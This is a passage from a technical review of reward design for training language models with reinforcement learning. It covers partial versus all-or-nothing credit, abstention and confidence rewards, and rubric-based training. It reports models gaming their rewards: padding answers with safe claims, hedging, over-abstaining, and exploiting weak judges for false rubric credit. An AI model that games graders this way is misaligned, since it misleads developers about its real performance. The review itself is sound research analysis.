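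| Training reward | Complex single request | Instructions from earlier turns | System prompt | Reported average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.7 | 51.0 | 42.4 | 51.4 |
| All-or-nothing | 66.4 | 56.4 | 51.5 | 58.1 |
| Equal mix | 55.7 | 53.3 | 49.5 | 55.7 |
| Share of criteria met | 49.8 | 64.4 | 46.5 | 53.6 |

All-or-nothing reward has the highest average, but the category scores may contain misprints. The three scores for the equal mix average 52.8, not the reported 55.7, and the lower figure would put it last among the trained models. Linear credit also appears to make performance much worse on single requests and much better on earlier-turn instructions. Every other model in the paper does better on single requests than on earlier-turn instructions, so linear credit's two scores may be in each other's columns, which would not affect its average.

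He and colleagues offer two explanations for the result. One is that all-or-nothing reward makes the model work on all the criteria instead of a subset. The other is that linear credit may be noisier, because the judge can be wrong about any single criterion.

Judge errors also affect all-or-nothing reward, which makes the noise argument less clear. Suppose a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent. On a seven-item rubric, a perfect response would lose its entire reward 30% of the time, while a response that misses one criterion would wrongly earn full credit only 4% of the time. The errors would therefore mostly withhold reward from good work. He and colleagues did not test either explanation.

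Their benchmark may also favour the winner, all-or-nothing reward, because both credit a response only if it meets every criterion. A model trained with linear credit could meet more criteria in total and still score lower.

*Rubrics to Tokens* provides a check on this, because it compares the same two basic rewards on three smaller models and reports both measures. These are the AdvancedIF results, in percent:

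| Model | All criteria met: all-or-nothing reward | All criteria met: linear credit | Share of criteria met: all-or-nothing reward | Share of criteria met: linear credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 47.3 | 46.0 | 79.7 | 79.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32.1 | 30.9 | 72.3 | 72.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 35.3 | 36.3 | 73.5 | 73.5 |

Linear credit and all-or-nothing reward produce almost the same share of criteria met, and all-or-nothing reward produces slightly more complete successes on two of the three models. Across AdvancedIF, IFBench and IFEval (an older benchmark of checkable instructions), all-or-nothing reward leads in seven of nine comparisons of complete success. It also leads in six of nine comparisons of the share of requirements met, so strict scoring can't be the whole reason for its advantage. Its largest lead, eight points on IFEval with the Llama model, came in a comparison where training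 with linear credit became unstable.

### When complete success becomes rare

The case for all-or-nothing reward weakens as the number of requirements grows. If a model meets each of ten independent requirements 80% of the time, it meets all ten about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

| Requirements | Chance of meeting all | Chance that no attempt in a group of 8 meets all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 0.03% |
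| 5 | 33% | 4% |
| 10 | 11% | 40% |
| 20 | 1.2% | 91% |
| 40 | 0.01% | 99.9% |

Under all-or-nothing reward, GRPO learns nothing from the groups counted in the last column, while linear credit can still rank the attempts in almost all of them.

Real failures cluster, which makes complete success more common than the table suggests. Before training, the Qwen3-4B model in *Rubrics to Tokens* met 79% of AdvancedIF criteria, and 44% of its responses met all of them. If failures were independent, about 17% would have met them all, given the average of 7.6 criteria per conversation. But if failures cluster on particular prompts, those prompts may still produce group after group with no complete success.

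*MDP-GRPO* (2026) reports how often models met every requirement in prompts that had one to six of them. The untrained model's success rate fell below 10% by four requirements. With five, a model trained with standard GRPO succeeded about 12% of the time. A model trained with a version of GRPO meant to preserve the learning signal when successes are rare reached about 20%.

### What developers chose

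The number of requirements helps explain why two recent training projects used different rewards. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a 106-billion-parameter model at Amazon with all-or-nothing reward. They define the problem as following requests whose constraints must all hold at once, which is what this reward measures.

Chang and colleagues also used training data that kept complete success achievable. The 14,000 single-turn prompts have two to six requirements each, and the 13,000 conversations have an average of 2.7 criteria. They removed prompts that the model already solved more than 80% of the time, and those that a stronger teacher model failed in all four attempts. After this stage of training, the AdvancedIF score rose from 45.5% to 62.9% and the IFBench score from 63.8% to 77.8%. They did not train a version with partial credit, so these gains can't be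 attributed to the shape of the reward.

Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026), in *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, worked with much longer rubrics, with 10 to 40 criteria per prompt and a median of 19. As of June 2026, the best model on their public benchmark met every criterion on only 40.4% of tasks. They therefore wanted a reward that distinguishes a response meeting 28 of 30 criteria from one meeting 15. Their general formula is

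reward = share of required criteria met + α × share of bonus criteria met − β × share of penalty criteria violated

where α and β set the weights of the bonus and penalty. The intention is to reward extras without punishing their absence, and to punish violations without rewarding their avoidance. GRPO largely erases that distinction, because only differences between scores affect its updates, and giving 0.1 for meeting a criterion creates the same difference as taking away 0.1 for missing it.

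In the instruction-following experiment, Mehta and colleagues treated every criterion as required and set both weights to zero, leaving plain linear credit. They trained Qwen3-4B on about 900 prompts. The share of criteria the model met on held-out prompts rose from 57.9% to 73.4%, and its score on AdvancedIF, which requires meeting every criterion, rose from 28.2% to 36.6%. Linear credit can therefore increase complete success as well as partial success. The result comes from one training run, with no all-or-nothing run for comparison.

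### Making partial credit more specific

Linear credit can give the same score to two responses that meet entirely different requirements. *Replay Failures as Successes* (2025) calls this ambiguity and avoids it by changing the instruction. If a response meets three of five requirements, the method deletes the other two from the prompt and reuses the response as a complete success on the shorter instruction. The missed requirements are no longer in the prompt, so this should not teach the model to ignore requirements that are in the prompt.

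*ScopeIF* (2026) instead gives partial credit within each requirement, according to how badly the response violates it. Averaging these scores could favor a response that meets fewer requirements. Suppose one response narrowly misses two requirements, scoring 0.9 on each, while another fully meets one and badly misses the other, scoring 1 and 0.1. The averages are 0.9 and 0.55, so the response that meets neither requirement scores higher. To prevent this, the method raises the reward by a distinct step for each requirement fully met, and uses the degree of violation only to score unmet requirements.

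*Rubrics to Tokens* also aims to remove ambiguity, using a separate model to estimate which tokens matter to each requirement. Relevant tokens get positive credit if the response meets the requirement and negative credit if it doesn't. The method standardises this credit within each response, averages it across requirements, and adds it at half weight to the usual advantage for the whole response. If a story contains the forbidden word "ride", most of the token-level penalty falls on that word and its neighbours. If the whole response must be in capital letters, nearly every token is equally relevant, so standardising leaves little token-level signal and the model being trained learns mainly from the whole-response reward.

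On AdvancedIF, adding token-level credit to linear credit raised the rate of complete success by 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 2.8 for Qwen2.5-7B. Adding it to all-or-nothing reward raised the rate by only 0.2 and 0.4 points. This fits the idea that token-level credit supplies information that the share of requirements met leaves out, although the Llama model showed the opposite pattern, gaining 1.3 points with linear credit and 2.7 with all-or-nothing reward. The credit also has to fall on the right tokens. Qwen3-4B scored 70.4% on IFEval with random token weights, compared with 83.0% with equal weights.

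### Which requirement goes missing

Most of these experiments report final scores, which can't show whether a model skips the hard requirement. Suppose two models each meet nine of ten requirements in every response, but one always misses the same requirement while the other misses a different one each time. Both would score 90% on requirements met and 0% on tasks completed. Only separate success rates for each requirement would reveal the difference. The AdvancedIF comparison gives results by type of conversation, and neither Chang and colleagues nor Mehta and colleagues compare rewards by which requirement the model missed.

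*MDP-GRPO* breaks down success by type of requirement. Training raised success on format, punctuation and length requirements close to the maximum, but produced limited gains on those that depend on knowledge, such as writing in a particular language. This pattern would appear if the model skipped the requirements that depend on knowledge, but also if it didn't know the language. Training on the language requirement alone could help tell these explanations apart.

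Shang and colleagues came closer to doing this because they tracked both requirements throughout training and changed only the reward. Qwen3-1.7B learned the alphabet rule in about half of its runs with all-or-nothing credit, so a lack of ability can't explain why it failed to learn the rule with linear credit.

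## Training experiments: answering, abstaining and stating confidence

A model can't skip just the hard part of a short factual question, but it can decline to answer. In theory, right-or-wrong grading never favours declining. Several experiments have given abstention its own score to see how this affects training.

### Adding a score for "I don't know"

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to compare two rewards. One gave 1 for a right answer and −1 for anything else. The other, a three-way reward, gave 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a collection of factual questions, with and without web pages to consult. Another language model judged the answers. The table gives percentages of CRAG test questions.

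| Model | Right-or-wrong: right | Wrong | Declined | Three-way: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, with web pages | 60.3 | 39.5 | 0.2 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama, without | 42.8 | 57.2 | 0.0 | 38.7 | 16.3 | 45.0 |
| Qwen, with web pages | 53.7 | 45.3 | 1.0 | 50.4 | 17.3 | 32.3 |
| Qwen, without | 35.3 | 64.5 | 0.2 | 24.9 | 8.7 | 66.4 |

Before training, the models declined to answer between 8% and 21% of the questions. Right-or-wrong reward nearly eliminated this abstention. The three-way reward kept it and cut wrong answers, which the paper calls hallucinations, by at least half. It also reduced right answers, and Llama with web pages gave 3.7 percentage points fewer right answers and 20.1 points fewer wrong ones. In all four rows, the three-way reward produces the better model if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer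 does good.

The extra abstentions were largely appropriate. On a set of hard questions that almost no method got right, Llama with web pages declined 84.5% of the time after three-way training, while the model trained with right-or-wrong reward answered wrongly nearly every time. But on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems outside the training data, the three-way model declined only 2.7% of questions and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

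### How much credit an abstention should earn

If a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer −1 and an abstention a, the answer-or-abstain formula gives a confidence threshold for answering of (a + 1) / 2. Wei and colleagues tried three values of a. In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tried four values with two smaller models on multiple-choice medical questions.

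| Model | Abstention score | Bar | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.5 | 0.25 | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0 | 0.50 | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.5 | 0.75 | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.5 | 0.25 | 60.6 | 39.3 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.25 | 0.38 | 60.0 | 33.3 | 6.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0 | 0.50 | 55.7 | 27.0 | 16.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.3 | 0.65 | 48.0 | 10.3 | 41.0 |
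| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.5 | 0.25 | 49.1 | 50.8 | 0.0 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | −0.25 | 0.38 | 46.4 | 46.4 | 7.0 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0 | 0.50 | 15.0 | 6.0 | 78.0 |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 0.3 | 0.65 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |

All three models decline more as the abstention score rises, as the formula predicts. For Llama and Qwen the change is gradual, so a developer could adjust the score to control how often they decline. Granite goes from declining 7% of questions to 78% in one step of the score. Jha and colleagues tested on only about 100 questions, so differences of a few percentage points could be noise, but Granite's jump is too large to be explained that way.

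Granite lost little reward by abstaining on every question. With an abstention score of 0.3, it received 0.30 per question, while the Granite model trained with an abstention score of 0 would have averaged only about 0.32 under the same rule. A weak model has little to gain from answering when the abstention score is this high.

Wei and colleagues conclude that a score of 0 for abstaining works best, but they judge the models by the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, which also gives abstentions no value. If an abstention counts as half a right answer, the Llama model trained with 0.5 scores 51.6 and the one trained with 0 scores 49.2.

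### The abstention trap

A fixed three-way reward can also make a model decline questions it could have answered. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained the same Llama and Qwen models on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, with scores of 1, 0 and −1. Abstention rose quickly and accuracy fell early in training. In the worst case, with 64 questions per update, the Llama model soon declined every question and stopped learning.

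They call this the abstention trap and trace it to the makeup of GRPO's groups. Early in training, most of the groups that affect abstention contain only wrong answers and abstentions. GRPO's rescaling reinforces a lone abstention in such a group as strongly as it would reinforce a lone right answer.

GRPO can reinforce abstaining even when a group contains right answers. With scores of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer, it discourages an abstention only when right answers outnumber wrong ones in the group. In a group with one right answer, one abstention and six wrong answers, the advantages are 2.33, 0.90 and −0.54 respectively, so the abstention is reinforced. Before training, Llama got 38.7% of these questions right and 55.3% wrong, so many groups encouraged it to abstain.

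The more often a model abstains, the harder it becomes for training to reverse this. If each attempt has a 0.99 probability of abstaining, all eight attempts in a group abstain 92% of the time, and the group provides no learning signal for GRPO. A rare right answer would still receive a large positive advantage, but only if the model produced one during training.

The remedy combines a group-dependent reward with a training schedule. If any of the eight attempts in a group is right, right answers score 1, while wrong answers and abstentions score −1. If none is right, abstentions score 1 and wrong answers score −1. In the first half of training, half of the questions use ordinary right-or-wrong reward, under which a group containing only errors and abstentions has no effect on training. In the second half, all questions use the group-dependent reward.

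| Natural Questions, percent | Llama: right | Wrong | Declined | Qwen: right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 38.7 | 55.3 | 6.0 | 23.0 | 44.5 | 32.5 |
| Right-or-wrong | 56.3 | 43.7 | 0.0 | 37.0 | 63.0 | 0.0 |
| Fixed three-way | 34.9 | 11.5 | 53.6 | 11.9 | 5.1 | 83.0 |
| KARL | 42.7 | 16.7 | 40.6 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 49.5 |

Models trained with KARL give more right answers than those trained with the fixed three-way reward, but also more wrong ones. Gao and colleagues rate KARL higher on a reliability score that penalises heavy abstention. If a wrong answer cancels a right one, as in the three-way reward, KARL scores higher for Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but lower for Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). Qwen's apparent overcaution under the three-way reward was therefore the better response to that reward.

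The group-dependent reward also encourages some guessing. If a model has a 10% chance of answering a question correctly, a group of eight answers contains at least one right answer 57% of the time, and in those groups an abstention scores no better than an error. When Gao and colleagues trained Llama only on questions that it already answered correctly about 90% of the time, it declined just 0.5% of the test questions and got 51.0% wrong. When the whole first half of training used a right-or-wrong reward, the model stopped abstaining and never resumed, because it no longer produced any abstentions to reinforce.

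### Whether the results conflict

The TruthRL and KARL results differ mainly in degree. In both, right-or-wrong reward eliminated abstention, and a fixed three-way reward reduced errors with some loss of right answers. Wei and colleagues also tested their models on Natural Questions. Without web pages, their three-way Llama model declined 25.3% of the questions, while the version Gao and colleagues trained declined 53.6%. For Qwen, the figures are 51.5% and 83.0%.

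Both teams began with the same two models, so the starting model can't explain this gap. Wei and colleagues trained on CRAG and let the model reason before answering, while Gao and colleagues trained on Natural Questions and limited the reply to a short answer of 64 tokens. No experiment has changed these conditions one at a time, so it isn't clear which mattered most.

When Wei and colleagues replaced the language-model judge with a simple rule-based checker, the trained Llama model also collapsed, declining 96.4% of the questions and getting none right. A checker that rejects correct answers because of unexpected wording makes more training groups appear to contain only errors and abstentions.

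In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) give the clearest evidence that the model's starting point matters. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia, giving it 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and a fixed score for declining. When they started from the ordinary model and set the score for declining at 0.20, it declined 92.1% of questions and got none right. When they first trained it on 5,000 examples of successful searches by a stronger model, the same reward led it to decline 23.9% and get 48.8% right.

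When training started from the ordinary model, even a score of 0.05 for declining led the model to abstain on 99.9% of questions. By the formula, it should have answered whenever it had more than a 5% chance of being right. The model trained with no credit for declining got 49.3% of questions right, so abstaining almost every time earned far less reward than answering would have. GRPO's rescaling of rewards within each group is a likely cause, because in a group with no right answer, a score of 0.05 for declining has the same effect as a score of 0.5.

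A model can also abstain too little at the start. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite almost never declined before training, and it never did after training with an abstention score of −0.25. Jha and colleagues then fine-tuned it on examples in which a random 30% of the answers read "I don't know". After further training with a score of −0.5, it declined 39% of the problems, but the share it got right was lower, at 35% compared with 66%.

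### Setting the credit question by question

Zhang and colleagues avoid a single fixed score by measuring how often a model answers each training question correctly, before abstention training begins. If that rate is p, the base score for declining is

1 − p^γ

where γ is a setting between 0 and 1 that they call the courage factor. With γ at 1, declining earns 0.9 on a question the model gets right 10% of the time and 0.2 on one it gets right 80% of the time. With γ at 0.2, these scores fall to 0.37 and 0.04. Answering then has the higher expected score when p is above about 0.25, instead of 0.5.

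The method also lowers the score, to as little as −1, when the model abstains more often than expected. This reduction may be what prevents collapse. In a group of wrong answers and abstentions, GRPO responds only to which of the two scores higher, so the push towards abstention reverses only when abstaining scores less than a wrong answer.

With γ at 0.2, the warm-started model got 52.9% of questions right and declined 19.2%. It got 66.2% of the questions it answered right, up from 55.9% without credit for declining. A fixed score of 0.20 for declining gave almost the same accuracy on answered questions (64.9%) but fewer right answers overall (48.8%). Without the warm start, the per-question method got 45.9% right, whereas every positive fixed score tested led to collapse.

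Declining is the correct response to a question that has no answer. In *When Silence Is Golden*, Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained models on questions about who held a position or relationship at a given time. "No Answer" earned 1 on an unanswerable question and 0 on an answerable one. A real answer could earn up to 2, because the reward added partial credit for overlapping words to credit for an exact match.

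That imbalance favours answering. If the model is sure what the answer would be if there is one, answering has the higher expected score as long as the chance that the question is unanswerable is below two-thirds. Reinforcement learning improved recognition of unanswerable questions by 20% over supervised training alone, but Zhou and colleagues found that it still carried a risk of overconfidence. The uneven scores may be one reason.

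### Credit for overlapping words

Search agents have also stopped answering when they received no credit for abstaining. Developers often reward these agents with exact match or word-level F1. If the reference answer is "Barack Obama", the reply "President Barack Obama" earns 0 under exact match and 0.8 under F1.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, compared the two rewards on Qwen2.5 models trained with PPO. They also tried a version of F1 that subtracted 0.1 if the model never searched and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. The table shows the average percentage of exact matches across seven test sets.

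| Training reward | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 28.8 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| F1 with the two penalties | 42.9 | 32.1 |

Plain F1 did worst as a reward, even when the researchers measured performance by F1. During the failure, the share of questions the model answered dropped sharply, while its accuracy on those it answered stayed about the same. Xu and colleagues call this answer avoidance and point out that a missing answer earns the same zero as a wrong one.

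This explanation is incomplete, because exact match also gives zero for both. F1 gives the model more reason to answer, since a single correct word earns some credit. Never answering is the worst possible policy under either reward, so the collapse must be a failure of training rather than an optimum. The comparison also doesn't show whether exact match would have gained as much from the same two penalties.

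Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, found the opposite ranking with a model of 0.8 billion parameters. They trained it with GRPO using one of three rewards, which were exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for a correctly formatted reply, with three random seeds for each. Training on the exact-match reward gave the worst results with every seed, even on the exact-match metric, and plain F1 did not lead the model to avoid answering. The best run raised the exact-match score from 9.2% to 35.2%.

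A small model seldom gets an answer exactly right, so F1 probably helped by ranking its failed attempts, as partial credit does elsewhere when success is rare. That doesn't explain the collapse Xu and colleagues saw. Model size doesn't explain it either, because Jayadas and colleagues note that an earlier comparison at 7 billion parameters also favoured F1. They say the trigger for answer avoidance remains unknown.

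*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports that in preliminary runs with exact match, the model wrote very long answers to raise the chance of including the right one, so the researchers switched to F1. Strict exact match would give such answers no credit, so their checker probably accepted any reply that contained the reference answer. That rule encourages hedging, which F1 discourages by penalizing extra words.

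### Rewarding the absence of errors

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, used a binary retrieval-augmented reward (Binary RAR). A judge compares the whole response with documents from the web and gives 1 if it finds no contradiction and 0 if it finds any. A response that declines to answer contradicts nothing, so it earns as much as a correct answer.

The bar is then 1 under the answer-or-abstain formula, so declining is at least as good as answering unless the model is certain. After training, Qwen3-8B declined 55.2% of the questions in PopQA, a test of obscure facts, and 27.5% of those in GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. Wrong answers fell by 44.4% on PopQA and 21.7% on GPQA. When the researchers told the model to make its best guess, it largely kept its earlier accuracy, so it had not lost the underlying knowledge.

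A penalty for moving away from the starting model may explain why the trained model did not decline every question. Under such a penalty, responses with the same reward keep their relative probabilities. Suppose the starting model answers a question correctly 30% of the time, answers wrongly 60% of the time and declines 10% of the time. If training removes the wrong answers and keeps the other responses in proportion, the model answers correctly 75% of the time and declines 25% of the time. Chen and colleagues also stopped training if any general ability fell by more than 10%.

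#### Long answers

The same reward is harder to earn with a longer answer. If each claim is independently true with probability 0.95, an answer with ten claims is free of errors 60% of the time and one with twenty claims 36% of the time. A model could therefore improve its score by making fewer claims. Chen and colleagues report that the model mostly did not do this, and that it made nearly as many correct claims as before and far fewer false ones.

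All-or-nothing reward lowered the share of false claims from 76.2% to 45.8%, while a graded score based on checking each claim separately lowered it to 51.7%. The graded score also reduced performance on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general helpfulness, by 22.8%, compared with 1.4% for the all-or-nothing reward. However, the two rewards used different checking procedures, so the credit curve may not account for the whole difference. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) includes a similar all-or-nothing term in a reward with several parts.

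A precision-only reward scores an answer by the share of its claims that are true, regardless of their number. Suppose an answer makes four claims with probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 of being true, for an expected precision of 0.74. Deleting the last two raises it to 0.93. Keeping all four and adding four safe generalities, each 99% likely to be true, raises it to 0.86. A model can therefore raise its expected reward without learning anything, either by cutting its less certain claims or by padding the answer with safe ones.

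*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) found that training could lead models to pad their answers. The researchers trained models with different combinations of rewards for precision, detail and relevance, and a judge compared their answers with the original model's.

| Reward | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Precision | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 54.4% |
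| Precision, detail and relevance | 45.7% |

When the model was rewarded only for precision, some of the facts in its answers were less relevant to the question. Adding a reward for detail raised precision and detail but made the answers worse, because the model added true but general statements that had little to do with the question. Adding a reward for relevance instead raised precision by 23.1 points and detail by 23% over the original model. The experiment confirms that precision is an incomplete goal, but not that rewarding precision makes answers shorter.

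Rewarding only coverage is the opposite mistake. Ryu and colleagues found that models trained this way wrote longer answers with more unnecessary and false content. They won only 10.6% of comparisons with the original model on one set of medical questions and 22.1% on another, while models trained with the combined precision and coverage reward won 68.0% and 74.1%.

### Rewards for stated confidence

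A model can give an answer and say how likely that answer is to be right, instead of choosing between answering and declining. Examiners have tried the same with students. To encourage honest probabilities, the reward has to be a proper scoring rule, under which stating the true probability, whatever it is, gives the best expected score.

The Brier score is the best-known example. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the result, where the result is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and lower is better. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract it from ordinary right-or-wrong credit:

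reward = result − (confidence − result)²

Suppose a model's answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 0.7 | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 | 0.40 |

A model with a 0.7 chance of being right earns the most, on average, by reporting a confidence of 0.7. Stating zero confidence works like abstaining, since it earns nothing whether the answer is right or wrong, while stating full confidence risks losing a whole point. With an honest report, the expected reward is the square of the probability of being right, here 0.7², or 0.49. Because this reward rises with the probability, the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right.

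Both terms are necessary, because with the Brier term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong and stating zero confidence. Replacing the Brier term with the logarithmic score, another proper rule, brings the problem back, because the penalty for uncertainty can be larger than the credit for being right. With natural logarithms, a deliberately wrong answer at zero confidence earns more on average than an honest answer that has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues prove that their guarantee extends to bounded proper rules, whose penalties can't grow without limit.

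The method, called RLCR, was tested on Qwen2.5-7B. The main training set was a version of HotpotQA with some of the needed passages removed. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several passages. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy, so 0 is ideal.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | Calibration error | Accuracy on six other test sets | Calibration error |
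|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA but lowered accuracy by about one point. On unfamiliar test sets, right-or-wrong reward made calibration worse than before training, while RLCR roughly halved the error to 0.21, which is still large. Some of the gap is unsurprising, because the model trained with right-or-wrong reward was never rewarded for stating its confidence accurately. But asking it to analyse its uncertainty first only lowered its error on HotpotQA to 0.34. A separate model trained to predict whether that model's answers were right had an error of 0.07 on HotpotQA, almost as low as RLCR's.

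Unlike a fixed abstention score, stated confidence lets a user choose a threshold after training and ignore answers below it. Wei and colleagues object that models trained with RLCR still answer every question, including those beyond their knowledge. A threshold would filter out those answers if the stated confidence were accurate, but the errors on unfamiliar questions suggest that it often isn't.

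Later work varies what the model reports and how the reward scores it. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses confidence stated in both the reasoning and the final answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) builds on RLCR to train models to reason about a range of possible answers. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) works out which rewards encourage both accuracy and honest confidence, and notes that two other recently proposed rewards are not proper.

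One of the two uses the absolute difference between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy as its score. Without the smoothing, this rule would reward overclaiming, because the best report would be full confidence for any answer more likely right than wrong. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, stating 0.7 gives an expected difference of 0.42, while stating 1 gives 0.30. Squaring the difference removes this incentive because large errors then count disproportionately more.

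### Credit for judging one's own proof

Overclaiming is harder to score in a mathematical proof, because a faulty argument can reach a correct result. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) describes a model that writes proofs and assesses its own work. A second model, the verifier, looks for errors in the proof, and a further check tests whether the errors it reports are real. Training rewards the proof writer for an accurate assessment as well as for a good proof, so the model gets more reward for admitting a flaw than for claiming that a flawed proof is correct.

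In a simplified version, a correct proof earns 0.8 and an accurate verdict on whether the proof is correct earns 0.2. A flawed proof presented as correct earns nothing, while the same proof with an honest admission of the flaw earns 0.2. Finding and fixing the flaw earns the full 1, so the model still has a strong incentive to improve the proof.

If the only choices are "correct" and "flawed", claiming success earns more reward on average whenever the proof is more likely right than wrong, however much credit the verdict carries. A developer who wanted a stricter standard would need to penalize false claims more than needless doubt. If the verifier misses an error, a model that honestly admits the error loses the 0.2 for disagreeing with the verdict, which is one reason to check the verifier's work as well. *DeepSeekMath-V2* reports strong results in competition mathematics, but those results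 measure proof quality, not how often the model claims too much.

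## Training experiments: what weighted-sum rubrics teach

A model trained on a weighted sum of rubric criteria can raise its score in two ways without giving better answers. It can get credit for criteria it hasn't met, because the judge makes mistakes. Or it can meet more criteria while getting worse on qualities that the rubric omits or gives little weight.

Researchers can separate these causes by changing one part of the grading at a time. If two judges score the same responses against the same rubric, any difference in scores comes from the judges. If the same judges change which response they prefer when they use the rubric, the rubric is the more likely cause.

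### The same rubric with different judges

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) made both comparisons. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. The rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated criteria. In each domain, one run used a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the results but had no influence on training.

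On the untrained model's responses, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in each domain.

To measure what training did with these errors, the researchers compared checkpoints 25 updates apart. They looked at criteria that the training judge rejected at one checkpoint and accepted at the next. The exploitation rate is the share of this new credit that all three panel judges reject:

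exploitation rate = weight of new credits the whole panel rejects / weight of all new credits

| Domain | Weak judge, start to end of training | Strong judge, range during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% to 65% | 15% to 21% |
| Science | 63% to 75% | 19% to 28% |

The rate rose under the weak judge and showed no upward trend under the strong one. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters gave almost the same result as the smaller model when they trained on the medical prompts with the weak judge. In each case, the rate started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

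The rate can rise without the model getting more false credit. Suppose 30 new credits are deserved and 20 are not, so the rate is 40%. If genuine progress then slows to 10 deserved credits while the false ones stay at 20, the rate rises to 67%. But the weak-judge medical model also later got worse on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations with rubrics written by physicians, where its score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 updates and then fell to 0.277. The model trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and finished at 0.316.

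The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of responses that medical and science experts had graded, its members scored between 79 and 81 on a 100-point measure of agreement with the experts. GPT-OSS-120B scored 80 and GPT-4o-mini about 75. Requiring all three judges to reject a credit makes the exploitation rate a conservative estimate, but it doesn't remove errors that all three share.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found a similar divergence in Qwen3 models. They also trained on RubricHub with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 updates they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade answers to benchmark questions outside the training data. On the hard part of HealthBench, Sonnet's score for the 8-billion-parameter model peaked at 31.2% after about 240 updates and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, to 72%. Because the two scores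 moved in opposite directions, the gap can't be explained by GPT-4o-mini being more generous by a constant amount. On ResearchQA, a set of research questions, the score from Sonnet fell 22 points from its peak.

Yang and colleagues also report an "overclaim" fraction, the share of all criteria that the training judge accepts and the stronger judge rejects. Despite the name, it measures excess credit from the training judge, which a model can receive without claiming anything false. After 600 updates, the training judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 87.7% of the HealthBench criteria. The stronger judge, Sonnet, rejected nearly half of those, for an overclaim fraction of 41.5%. Sonnet alone accepted another 2.5% of the criteria.

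### Full credit for half a criterion

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 false credits by what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 described each failure in a sentence, and a smaller model assigned it to a category.

- In 36.0% of cases, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some of them.
- In 34.6%, the judge treated something unstated as if the response had said it.
- In 29.4%, the judge accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic in place of the specific point.

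In nearly all the cases in the first category, a criterion required two things and the response supplied only one. Under the grading instructions, the judge had to reject a criterion if any part was missing, so credit for each item was meant to be all-or-nothing. The judge instead gave full credit for meeting part of the criterion.

This changes the credit curve inside the criterion. Suppose a judge gives full credit with probability e when only one part of a two-part criterion is met. The expected credit is then 0 for neither part, e for one part and 1 for both. If e is 0.6, the easy part earns 0.6 and the hard part adds only 0.4, so the model has less reason to attempt the hard part than it would under linear credit, where each part earns 0.5. The study doesn't report e. Its 36.0% figure is the share of errors that took this form, not the probability that a judge accepts a half-met criterion.

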